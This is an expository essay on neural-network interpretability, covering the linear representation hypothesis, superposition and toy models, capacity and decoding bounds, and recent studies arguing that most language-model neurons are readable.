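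Their test of uncertainty partly supports intensity as scaling, under which a less certain feature has a shorter vector. Given sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the model's vector got shorter as the two days became closer to equally likely. But it mostly stayed close to one day's ray, whereas adding a weak Monday vector to a weak Tuesday vector would have put it between the two rays.

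A model can also represent something as a circle without using that circle to calculate. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August. The model's representations of the months form a circle at the word "August", but the model does not rotate around it to find the answer. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same 28 neurons it uses for ordinary sums, and converts 14 to February in later layers. When the researchers copied the intermediate result into an unrelated addition problem, the model output 14 or 114. In more than 60 percent of such trials, it output the expected sum or that sum plus 100. Anyone who defines features by use therefore has to specify which step of the calculation they mean.

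### One count, four numbers

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, uses a curved feature to represent how many characters the current line contains. The model needs this count to predict line breaks in text with lines of fixed width. A linear probe recovers the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, which by itself would look like strong evidence for a single "character count" direction.

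No single direction represents the count. The average activation vectors for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 percent of their variation. Changing the vector only within those six dimensions was enough to change where the model broke the line. A sparse dictionary describes the same curve with ten entries. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and usually two are active at a time.

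So the model has one feature if we count quantities, six if we count dimensions, ten if we count dictionary entries and 150 if we count values. Gurnee and colleagues regard the curve and the ten entries as two descriptions of the same thing. They say the dictionary imposes a "complexity tax", because it breaks one simple object into many pieces and interactions. But the dictionary also led them to the curve, which they would otherwise have had trouble finding unless they already knew what to look for.

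### Codes in which size carries meaning

Circles and curves leave both parts of the hypothesis standing. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a code that breaks intensity as scaling. They trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time into a single vector, to repeat up to nine symbols drawn from a set of thirty. Each symbol has roughly the same direction wherever it occurs, and its size records its position. In simplified form, the sequence c, a, b might become

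$$h = e_c + 0.1\,e_a + 0.01\,e_b$$

where $e_c$ is the vector for c, and so on. The network outputs the largest symbol, subtracts it, and continues with what remains. The researchers call these "onion" representations. A small $e_b$ doesn't mean that b is faint or doubtful. It means that b comes late.

They checked this by editing the stored sequence. In networks of width 64, adding a suitably scaled difference between two symbols replaced one with the other 87 percent of the time. Edits that assumed each position has its own set of dimensions never worked at that width, but always worked at width 1,024. The onion code therefore seems to arise because smaller networks have too few dimensions to give each position its own set. It suits only tasks that recall items in order, and they did not test whether transformers learn it.

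As Elhage and colleagues point out, whether a representation is linear depends on what we count as a feature. If "b in third place" is a feature, the onion vector is a sum of features after all. There are then 270 features in 64 dimensions, more than four per dimension. But they use only about thirty directions, and 64 dimensions have room for all of those to be at right angles.

### Hewitt's steering vectors

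Small recurrent networks are very different from large language models. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) looked for counterexamples in ordinary language models and ordinary steering tasks, such as making responses negative in tone. He used gradient descent, the method that trains networks, to search for vectors with unusual effects. In his first experiment, he found a single vector $v$ that steers the model towards four different tasks depending on its strength: adding $\alpha_1 v$ steers it towards the first task alone, $\alpha_2 v$ towards the second alone, and so on. If scaling a vector changed only the intensity of a feature, a larger multiple would produce more of the same behaviour. In the second experiment, two vectors each steered towards their own task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third one, which contradicts the idea that features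 compose by addition.

An obvious objection is that these vectors are unnatural, since optimisation can find strange vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions, and the model may never produce anything like them on normal text. Hewitt doesn't accept that other steering vectors are more natural. The usual alternatives are averages of activations or entries from a sparse autoencoder, and he notes that averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd objects too. Optimised vectors also steer better and with fewer side effects. He asks anyone who relies on naturalness to define it in a way that excludes his examples, and accepts that such a definition may exist.

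Other results give him some support. Gao (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, notes that the same steering vector can work on one input and fail on the next, which is puzzling if a concept has the same direction for every input. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, decomposed steering vectors for 950 concepts in a small Gemma model into sparse-autoencoder entries. The entries for the intended concepts appeared no more often than chance would predict. Either the steering vectors or the autoencoder entries are not the model's features, and either way successful steering is poor evidence about how the model represents a concept.

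That last point also limits what Hewitt's experiments show. They are good evidence that a direction can have different effects at different strengths, but weaker evidence about how the model builds its own activation vectors from text. It therefore isn't safe to assume that a steering vector or a safety monitor will behave linearly. One possible test of naturalness is to check whether ordinary text ever produces activations in the region in question, as Gupta and colleagues did for the weekday circle.

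### Which counts support premise 1

Some arguments for a very large number of features are based on the range of questions a model can answer. Olah observed that a sparse autoencoder with 13 million features had found some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but that Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. He inferred that there were at least a hundred times more features to find. Smith objects that this follows only if every piece of knowledge has its own direction. A chess program may move its knights correctly because of the way many of its parts work together, with no feature for the rule. Smith later wrote that he should have been bolder and called his essay "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong".

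If some knowledge has no feature of its own, a count of things people can name will overstate what a network has to store. Counting values also overstates it, since 150 character counts need only six dimensions. But networks are still short of space when features are multidimensional. Engels and colleagues revised the superposition hypothesis to say that activation vectors are sums of many low-dimensional features, which still far outnumber the dimensions. Treating the seven days of the week as one feature shortens the list of features, but that feature takes up at least two dimensions.

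The fifty attributes should count as features because circuits read them, not simply because fifty axes are enough to describe the activations. Any thousand vectors in a fifty-dimensional space can be written with fifty coordinates, however badly they overlap, so if we counted axes, no network could ever have more features than dimensions. The character-count curve should count for the same reason, since Claude's attention layers rotate it as a whole to compare the current position with the line width.

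Premise 1 is therefore most defensible as the claim that the features that later layers read would need more dimensions in total than the network has if none of them overlapped. This version also works for features that are circles or curves. However, the onion code fits extra features into the same directions at different magnitudes. It shows that a network can represent that many features without the overlap between distinct directions that premise 2 describes.

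## Why limited width favours overlapping codes

A layer with fewer dimensions than useful features can either leave some features out or let feature directions overlap. Overlap is the better option if it causes little error, which depends on how small the overlaps can be and how often they do harm.

### How much room there is

A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another. If the directions need only be nearly at right angles, the number grows exponentially with $m$. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give a short proof of this standard result using random directions. Toss a coin for each coordinate and write $1/\sqrt m$ for heads and $-1/\sqrt m$ for tails. Every direction made this way has length 1. The inner product of any two is a sum of $m$ small terms with random signs, so most of it cancels,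 and the chance that its size exceeds $\mu$ is at most $2e^{-m\mu^2/2}$. Since $n$ directions form about $n^2/2$ pairs, a set with no overlap above $\mu$ must exist as long as

$$n < e^{m\mu^2/4}$$

For a tolerance of 0.2, that guarantees about 22,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions. Doubling the width to 2,000 squares the number, giving about 485 million.

There is also a floor. If $n$ directions of length 1 share $m$ dimensions, the Welch bound, which dates from 1974, says that the largest overlap is at least

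$$\sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}$$

For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the bound is about 0.03. A million features in the same space raise it only to 0.032. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, note that a code meets the bound exactly only if it is an equiangular tight frame, an evenly spread set of directions in which every pair overlaps by the same amount. The simplest case is three directions in a plane at 120 degrees, whose overlap of 1/2 matches the formula.

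Even overlaps as small as 0.03 add up, because each feature overlaps with thousands of others. Shi and colleagues give the matching bound on the total: the squared overlaps, summed over all ordered pairs of distinct features, are at least $n(n-m)/m$. In the example that is 90,000, or 9 per feature, while a feature's squared overlap with itself is 1. So if every feature were active at once, with independent values of equal variance, the interference in a reading would on average have at least nine times the variance of the feature being read. Even the best linear decoder would have a total squared error of at least $n-m=9{,}000$ times the variance of one feature, compared with 10,000 times for guessing the average every time.

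Sparsity usually keeps this interference small. Suppose every overlap is 0.03 in size, features are either 0 or 1, and only 20 are active. If the signs of the overlaps are random, the interference in a reading is typically about $0.03\times\sqrt{20}\approx 0.13$, so a threshold at one half usually separates present features from absent ones. But if all 20 overlaps happen to be positive, they add up to 0.6, and an absent feature looks present.

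### The toy model

Geometry shows that such codes are possible. To find out whether training produces them, Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input is a list of $n$ made-up features. Each is 0 with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into $m$ dimensions and tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

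The column $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. The network is a *tied* autoencoder because the same matrix writes the features into $h$ and reads them out again. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance $I_i$:

$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x_i')^2$$

Without the ReLU, the network never stores more than $m$ features. Its loss then behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2+\sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

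The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second, which measures interference, rises as those features overlap. In the linear network, representing an extra feature always raises the second sum by at least as much as it lowers the first.

The ReLU removes some of the interference. When features are very sparse, most inputs with any active feature have only one. If only feature $i$ is active, with value 1, the loss from its interference with feature $j$ becomes $I_j\,\text{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2$. With zero bias, this is zero whenever the overlap $W_j\cdot W_i$ is negative, and a negative bias can cancel small positive overlaps too.

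Elhage and colleagues first trained the network to store five features of different importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, it stored the two most important ones in a dimension each and did not store the rest. At 80 percent sparsity it stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90 percent it stored all five as a pentagon.

Five directions in a plane can't all be at least 90 degrees apart, so each feature in the pentagon has a positive overlap of 0.31 with its two neighbours. The network can cancel that overlap with a negative bias and compensate by making its vectors longer. If we choose the length and bias so that a lone feature with value 1 reads as exactly 1 and its neighbours read as 0, then a lone feature with value 0.5 reads as 0.28. The network can therefore represent a fifth feature, but it underestimates weak ones.

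### Sharp changes

Changing the sparsity or importance gradually can change the arrangement abruptly. A small calculation shows why. Take the earlier code that stores two on-off features in opposite directions along one dimension, and give the first feature importance 1 and the second importance $I$. Each is active with probability $p$. If the network drops the second feature and always outputs 0 for it, the expected loss is $Ip$. If it drops the first, the loss is $p$. If it stores both, it errs only when both are active, and the loss is $p^2(1+I)$. Sharing is therefore best when

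$$\frac{p}{1-p} < I < \frac{1-p}{p}$$

At $p=0.05$, the network should share the dimension unless one feature is more than 19 times as important as the other. The range of importance ratios that favours sharing narrows as the features become denser, and disappears at $p=0.5$. At either edge of this range, the losses of two arrangements cross, and the best arrangement switches abruptly from one to the other.

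Elhage and colleagues ran this test with features that vary between 0 and 1, training ten networks for each combination of sparsity and importance. The networks ignored the second feature, stored both features in the dimension, or gave the dimension to the second feature alone. Elhage and colleagues found sharp borders between these outcomes, which they call a phase change. In an exact calculation published alongside the paper, Tom McGrath found another outcome when sparsity is low and both features matter, in which the network gives both the same sign and confuses them.

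The same thing happens in larger arrangements. "Toy Models of Superposition" started with a regular pentagon of equally important features and made one feature rarer. The pentagon bent gradually, giving that feature less room, until the feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others. At that point the best solution became two pairs of opposite features, with the rare feature dropped.

### Dividing up the dimensions

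*Capacity* measures what fraction of a dimension a feature gets. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* defines it as

$$C_i=\frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

where the sum includes the feature itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has capacity 1. The capacities of all features together cannot exceed the width. For directions of length 1, the calculation goes as follows.

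| Arrangement | Overlaps with the other features | Capacity of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair, one dimension | −1 | 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 | 1 |
| Triangle, two dimensions | −0.5 twice | 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3 | 2 |
| Pentagon, two dimensions | 0.31 twice, −0.81 twice | 1/(1 + 0.19 + 1.31) = 2/5 | 2 |

Each of these arrangements uses all of its space. Ten thousand features in 1,000 dimensions could average at most a tenth of a dimension each.

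When Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features' capacities clustered at a few fractions, including 3/4 for tetrahedra and 3/8 for square antiprisms, which are eight-cornered solids. Opposite pairs were the best solution over a wide range of sparsity. Many of the shapes are also solutions to the Thomson problem, which is to find how electrons that repel each other arrange themselves on a sphere. The researchers thought some of this looked "too elegant to be true" and was probably at least partly specific to their model.

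*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) has since proved why the shapes appear in this toy model. When the capacities add up to the full width, the features must split into groups that occupy separate subspaces at right angles, so features in different groups do not interfere. Within each group, the features must be evenly spread. In the paper's example of five features in three dimensions, rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, while heads and tails point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. The first three features each have a capacity of 2/3 and the other two each have 1/2, rather than the 3/5 that an even split would give. This matches what Elhage and colleagues had observed.

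Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on the value of the first part of a dimension compared with the last. If a feature gains most from its first small share of capacity, the network does best by spreading capacity over many features. If the gain grows with each additional share, the network should give some features a whole dimension and others nothing. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* works this out for a network that has to output a weighted sum of squared features, $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The answer depends on the kurtosis $\kappa=\mathbb{E}[x_i^4]$, a measure of how much a quantity consists of rare, large values. A feature shares its dimensions when

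$$\frac{2\lambda}{\kappa-1} < v_i < \lambda$$

where the cutoff $\lambda$ depends on the width and on the importance of all the features. More important features get a dimension to themselves, and less important ones get nothing.

If $\kappa$ is 3 (the kurtosis of a normal distribution) or less, the range is empty and no feature shares. A feature that is 0 except with probability $p$, when it is $\pm 1/\sqrt p$, has a kurtosis of $1/p$. If such features are active on 5 percent of inputs, $\kappa$ is 20, and they share whenever their importance is between about a tenth of the cutoff and the cutoff. If they are active on a third of inputs or more, they never share. Width is limited in both cases, so limited width produces overlap only if the features are also sparse enough.

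### What a decoder needs

A stored feature is useful only if something can read it. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study a decoder like the toy model's, which takes one inner product per feature and applies a fixed threshold. One of their codes has 50 features in 25 dimensions, with every overlap equal to 1/7 or −1/7. If $k$ features are active, each with value 1, then in the worst case an absent feature reads as $k/7$ and a present one as $1-(k-1)/7$. With three active features, the two readings are 3/7 and 5/7, so any threshold between them always works. With four, both readings are 4/7, so no threshold can separate them.

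Codes of this kind can provably tolerate about $\tfrac12\sqrt m$ active features in the worst case when features far outnumber dimensions. On random inputs they can tolerate many more as width grows, up to a limit on the order of $m/\log n$. For example, one input to the small code has six active features, and a single threshold correctly identifies all six.

Garg and colleagues instead ask how wide a layer must be for one linear map to read every combination of up to $k$ active features with an error below $\varepsilon$. If every overlap is below $\varepsilon/k$, then $k$ of them add up to less than $\varepsilon$. The random directions described earlier need a width proportional to $\log n/\mu^2$, so setting $\mu=\varepsilon/k$ gives a width on the order of $k^2\log n$ for fixed $\varepsilon$.

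A better choice of directions or linear decoder cannot reduce the required width much. Garg and colleagues prove that the width must be at least on the order of $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac nk$. The idea is that in a narrower layer, every sizeable group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than $\varepsilon/k$. So many pairs interfere this strongly that some feature is disturbed by at least $2k$ others. At least $k$ of those disturb it with the same sign, and an input that activates these $k$ features produces an error above $\varepsilon$.

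Adding a bias and a ReLU to each reading does not change this growth with $k$, because these functions never reverse the order of two readings. A ReLU did raise the two-feature code's average score from 0.5 to about 0.95, but that average gives little weight to rare combinations of features, whereas Garg and colleagues require the decoder to handle every combination.

Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that reconstructs sparse signals from few measurements, can do this with a width on the order of $k\log(n/k)$. Its decoder picks the feature values with the smallest total absolute value among all those that would produce the observed vector. When restricted to non-negative values, this search recovers the true values 2, 1 and 0 in the earlier example of three directions in a plane, where the ReLU decoder failed. All non-negative values that give the same point have the form $(2+c,\,1+c,\,c)$,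 and their total is smallest when $c=0$.

*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that much of the gap comes from requiring the decoder to succeed in the worst case. If the directions are random and the decoder only has to succeed with high probability on a given set of active features, one linear map needs a width on the order of $k\log n$.

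| Decoder | What it must read | Width that is enough, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| One linear map | Every combination of $k$ features | $k^2\log n$ |
| One linear map | A given combination, with high probability | $k\log n$ |
| Search for the smallest total | Every combination of $k$ features | $k\log(n/k)$ |

With 20 active features out of 10,000, the first expression is about 3,700 and the last about 124, using natural logarithms. But these expressions omit constants that matter. Vompa's formula gives 2,300 dimensions for an error below one half on every feature with 99 percent probability. To guarantee the same accuracy on every combination, the random construction by Garg and colleagues needs about 74,000 dimensions, more than the 10,000 needed to give each feature its own. These widths cover only storing and reading features. A layer that computes new features from overlapping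 ones faces further limits.

The layer has more than enough room for the information. Specifying which 20 of 10,000 features are active takes about 205 bits, and a thousand coordinates with 256 distinguishable levels each can hold 8,000. Shi and colleagues point out that, in general, width limits the number of messages only if precision is also fixed. The pressure on capacity therefore comes from the need to keep features in a form that the next layer can read with simple operations.

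### A human reader with a simple tool

A linear probe is a single linear map, so a person who relies on probes faces the $k^2$ limit. A layer could hold features that a search would recover exactly but that no fixed set of probes can read on every input. But the same limit applies to a single neuron in the next layer, which also takes a weighted sum and applies a nonlinearity. If the network can read a feature with one such neuron, a person can read it by copying that neuron's weights.

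The person is at a real disadvantage only if the network decodes over several layers. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can perform step-by-step sparse decoding, and infers that language models could pack features more densely than one-step tools can decode. But a person can run such an algorithm too. The mathematical gap is between simple decoders and more powerful ones, whoever uses them, so it gives premise 3 little support.

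All these decoders require the feature directions in advance, which is a bigger obstacle. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives conditions under which there is only one sensible set of directions. Suppose the true dictionary never needs more than $K$ features for an input, its directions are well behaved, and every combination of features occurs. Then any rival dictionary either needs at least $2K$ features for some input, or another dictionary beats it on size or on the number of features per input. The choice between fifty attributes and a thousand animals involved the same trade-off between dictionary size and features per input. The theorem addresses whether the right dictionary is unique, not whether there is a practical way to find it.

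### From toy models to language models

Elhage and colleagues generated their data by assuming that useful features outnumber dimensions (premise 1), are sparse, and differ in importance. Their experiments therefore support the step from premise 1 to overlapping directions, but not premise 1 itself.

They give less support to the second half of premise 2, which concerns units that mix unrelated concepts. The toy model applies its ReLU to the output, not to the hidden vector $h$, so rotating all the feature directions together does not change the loss. Its hidden coordinates are therefore arbitrary axes, like those of the residual stream. An MLP neuron has its own nonlinearity, and a theory of what such neurons respond to has to account for it.

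Correlations between features also affect how a network arranges them. Elhage and colleagues found that features that occur together tend to get directions at right angles, or neighbouring directions if there is no room, while features that never occur together tend to get opposite directions. To test more realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder to record which of 10,000 common words appear in passages from Wikipedia. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The months formed a circle, with "Christmas" near "December". Prieto and colleagues attribute the clusters and the circle to linear superposition, in which overlap between features helps the decoder.

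Someone reading such a code one direction at a time would find related concepts mixed together, which is easier to interpret than the jumble in premise 2. Ivanov and colleagues draw a similar distinction. A researcher would like to separate marine biology from abstract algebra if they share dimensions because they almost never occur together. But if the days of the week share dimensions because of their order, separating them discards information the model may use.

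The shapes also depend on the task. The network that outputs a sum of squares puts its overlapping features into one large block, while the ReLU autoencoder forms small polygons and solids. Both results assume independent features and a loss that depends directly on how accurately the network reproduces each feature's value or that feature's contribution to a known sum. A language model is trained only to predict the next token, without a list of features to represent, so it may have reason to store a feature only roughly or leave it out.

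The theory shows that a code with overlapping directions has a lower loss than one without overlap if there are more useful features than dimensions, the features are sparse enough, and the loss rewards recovering them through a decoder that can filter out interference. Small networks trained under these conditions learn such codes, but no theorem or toy experiment shows that a trained language model meets the conditions.

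## Whether trained networks are packed in this way

If premise 2 is right, trained networks should contain overlapping feature directions and neurons that respond to unrelated things. Until recently, most interpretability researchers thought they had found both. In 2026, several groups re-examined the neurons with better tools and concluded that most neurons are readable.

### The evidence up to 2023

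The classic examples come from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Its neuron 4e:55 responds strongly to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described a circuit that seemed to explain how such mixtures arise. A car feature in one layer appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next. They thought the network was storing the car signal there for later neurons to pick out again. Cammarata recalls in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this circuit introduced the idea of superposition. He adds that almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret.

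Neurons in language models looked just as hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) scored neurons from a small one-layer model on a rubric that ran up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used language models to explain neurons automatically. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable.

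Overlapping features would produce scores like these, but so would poor tools, a badly trained layer, or neurons that respond to properties the rater has no word for. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) offered more specific support for overlap. Sparse autoencoders trained on the network's early layers revealed curve detectors that researchers had not found by examining individual neurons, and split some polysemantic neurons into more uniform parts.

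### InceptionV1 revisited

Cammarata now works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability. In his essay, which he calls informal and a working hypothesis, he withdraws the conclusions he helped draw in 2020. He argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. He instead blames architectural problems in the later layers and weak tools that made those layers look worse than they were.

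In feature visualisation, an algorithm adjusts the pixels of an artificial image until a chosen neuron fires as strongly as possible. 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on the essay, explains how this can mislead researchers. Because InceptionV1's training set contains so many cats and dogs, the algorithm takes shortcuts and adds whiskers and fur to the artificial images, and researchers then conclude that the neuron detects animals. Cammarata's team constrained the algorithm to follow the activation patterns of real photographs. They also searched for images that minimise a neuron's value.

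On this interpretation, neuron 4e:55 detects V shapes. The pointed face of a fox, a jet of flame and the spray from a fireboat all raise its value, while round faces, balls and wheels lower it. Almost any two objects have something in common, so "V shape" would be a weak explanation if it covered only cats and cars. It is much stronger because it also covers flames and water jets, which nobody had chosen the label to fit.

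Cammarata reports a similar reinterpretation of the dog neurons. After tracing the circuit and cutting its connections, the team concluded that these neurons detect whether an object faces the camera, with its two sides symmetrical. Their signal then goes to the circuits that classify cars and those that classify dogs. Cammarata's main objection to the old reading is that no later neuron uses the combination, and storing a car feature among dog neurons doesn't help the network unless something downstream recovers it. He says that this was the only such circuit he ever saw and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published a second.

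He also retrained InceptionV1 with changes that designers have since introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same. In the new version, 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret. If a shortage of room had made the original neurons hard to interpret, the problem should have remained after retraining. The main weakness is that "easy to interpret" is his own judgment, although he has put the network online for anyone to browse.

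Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. A small version has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has several neurons for specific cars. So a smaller network makes coarser distinctions, whereas under the theory of superposition we would expect it to combine unrelated things.

In a harsher version of this test, Cammarata cut an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. He chose a layer that signals cannot bypass. All ten neurons were readable, and one of them, for curves and rings, replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. This is limited evidence against the theory, because toy models share dimensions only among features that are rare enough, and curves are common in photographs. The 300-fold range is better evidence because it includes late layers,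 whose concepts are rarer.

### Neurons that branch

Some neurons still respond to things that seem unrelated. Cammarata explains most of these cases by *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron acquires new responses during training that branch off from its earlier ones. In one language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In 高's visual example, a neuron for rapeseed flowers might extend to yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and end up responding to broccoli.

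This neuron's features aren't grouped arbitrarily, although an observer who saw only rapeseed and broccoli would call it polysemantic. If the neuron branched, each response is close to an earlier one, and a researcher can look for the missing steps. If a network instead combines features only because they rarely occur together, knowing one of a neuron's features gives almost no clue to the others. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1, followed the least interpretable neurons he could find, and saw their responses expand to reasonable, closely related features.

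The idea is easy to apply too broadly, since a path with enough intermediate steps connects almost any two concepts. But it can be tested, because if it is right, the responses should appear in order as training proceeds. It would also help to know whether the paths are shorter than those between random concepts.

### Circuits made of neurons

Neurons in many current language models differ slightly from the simple kind. Each one takes two weighted sums of its input, passes one of them through a smooth relative of ReLU called SiLU, and multiplies the results:

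$$a=\text{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot h)\,(w_{\text{up}}\cdot h),\qquad \text{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

It then adds $a\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream, where $w_{\text{out}}$ is a fixed vector. The second sum can be negative, so a neuron can fire strongly in either direction. Researchers call these directions the neuron's *poles* and interpret them separately.

The revival of the neuron in language models began before Cammarata's essay. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many neurons it takes to reproduce a particular behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B. The behaviour was subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for instance, the model should score "does" above "do". They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on the gap between the two scores, kept the top ones as a circuit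 $C$, and fixed every other neuron at its average value. If $m$ is the gap, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[m(C)]-\mathbb{E}[m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M)]-\mathbb{E}[m(\varnothing)]}$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with all its neurons fixed at their averages. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit preserves the whole gap. They also did the reverse, fixing only the circuit's neurons, to check that the behaviour disappeared.

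About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, so neuron circuits can be as small as those built from sparse-autoencoder latents. Earlier researchers had found neurons far worse, which Arora and colleagues attribute to two choices. The first was to compare latents with the *outputs* of the MLP layer, after the matrix $W_2$ has mixed the neurons together and made the coordinates arbitrary. Measuring the neurons before that matrix made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The second was the method of estimating each neuron's effect, and a better method closed the rest of the gap. It freezes the model's nonlinear steps at their values for a given input, treating the model as linear around that input.

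The team also traced how the model gets from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons encoded the intermediate steps, and the team could change the model's answer by changing those neurons.

If the model spread every feature thinly over thousands of neurons, a circuit of only 200 neurons should not have been able to handle agreement. This does not prove that each neuron has a single meaning, because the same 200 neurons may do other things in other texts.

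### Ninety percent with one main job

In his essay, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba language model, that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

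He acknowledges that the 90 percent figure is rough. It depends mostly on how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron fires for Donald Trump but also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. His tools made mistakes in the other direction as well. Because they used only the preceding text, they recorded unrelated functions for the *Titanic* neuron in places where it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". He says he would have left the figure out, but early reviewers felt lost without one.

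The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Cammarata, followed in November. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model replaces the single MLP in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 percent to zero. The model's loss, which measures its errors in predicting the next token, rose by only 2.9 percent. They conclude that most of a neuron's influence comes from its extreme values, roughly the top and bottom 3 percent.

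They then grouped each neuron's strong firings by circuit, meaning which earlier neurons drove the firing and which later ones used it, and called each group a *mode*. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. An appendix describes a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and the team tested the descriptions in three ways:

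- A model that had read only the description could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, when the alternative was random text.
- Agents used descriptions to write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.
- When the team switched a neuron off and replaced it with values simulated from its description, they recovered 73 percent of the damage that any such simulation could have repaired.

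The 95 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because a description that mentioned only Colorado could separate passages about Colorado from random ones while missing the tornadoes. The simulation test is harder because it requires the right value at each token, but it covers only strong activations, which are also the easiest for people to describe.

### What a neuron adds

Another way to judge a neuron is by its effect. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at the vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires in texts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in otherwise unrelated texts about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron adds "John". An automated description of when it fires did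 not mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases. This bears directly on premise 2. A neuron always adds the same vector, scaled or reversed, so if unrelated features shared a neuron, that vector should contain traces of both. The finding depends on a tool that translates vectors into concepts, so it could miss anything the tool cannot translate.

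Judging neurons by their effects is also a different test from the one in the older studies, which asked whether one description covers everything that makes a neuron fire. The John neuron still fails that older test. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) suggests that the new test is useful in practice. Single neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered models about as well as trained methods did.

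### Objections from size, setting and texts

The loss test in the companion paper used a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated it on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The group held the rise in loss at 2.9 percent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest has about 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many per token. The same pattern held in every family of dense models (those without experts).

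| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

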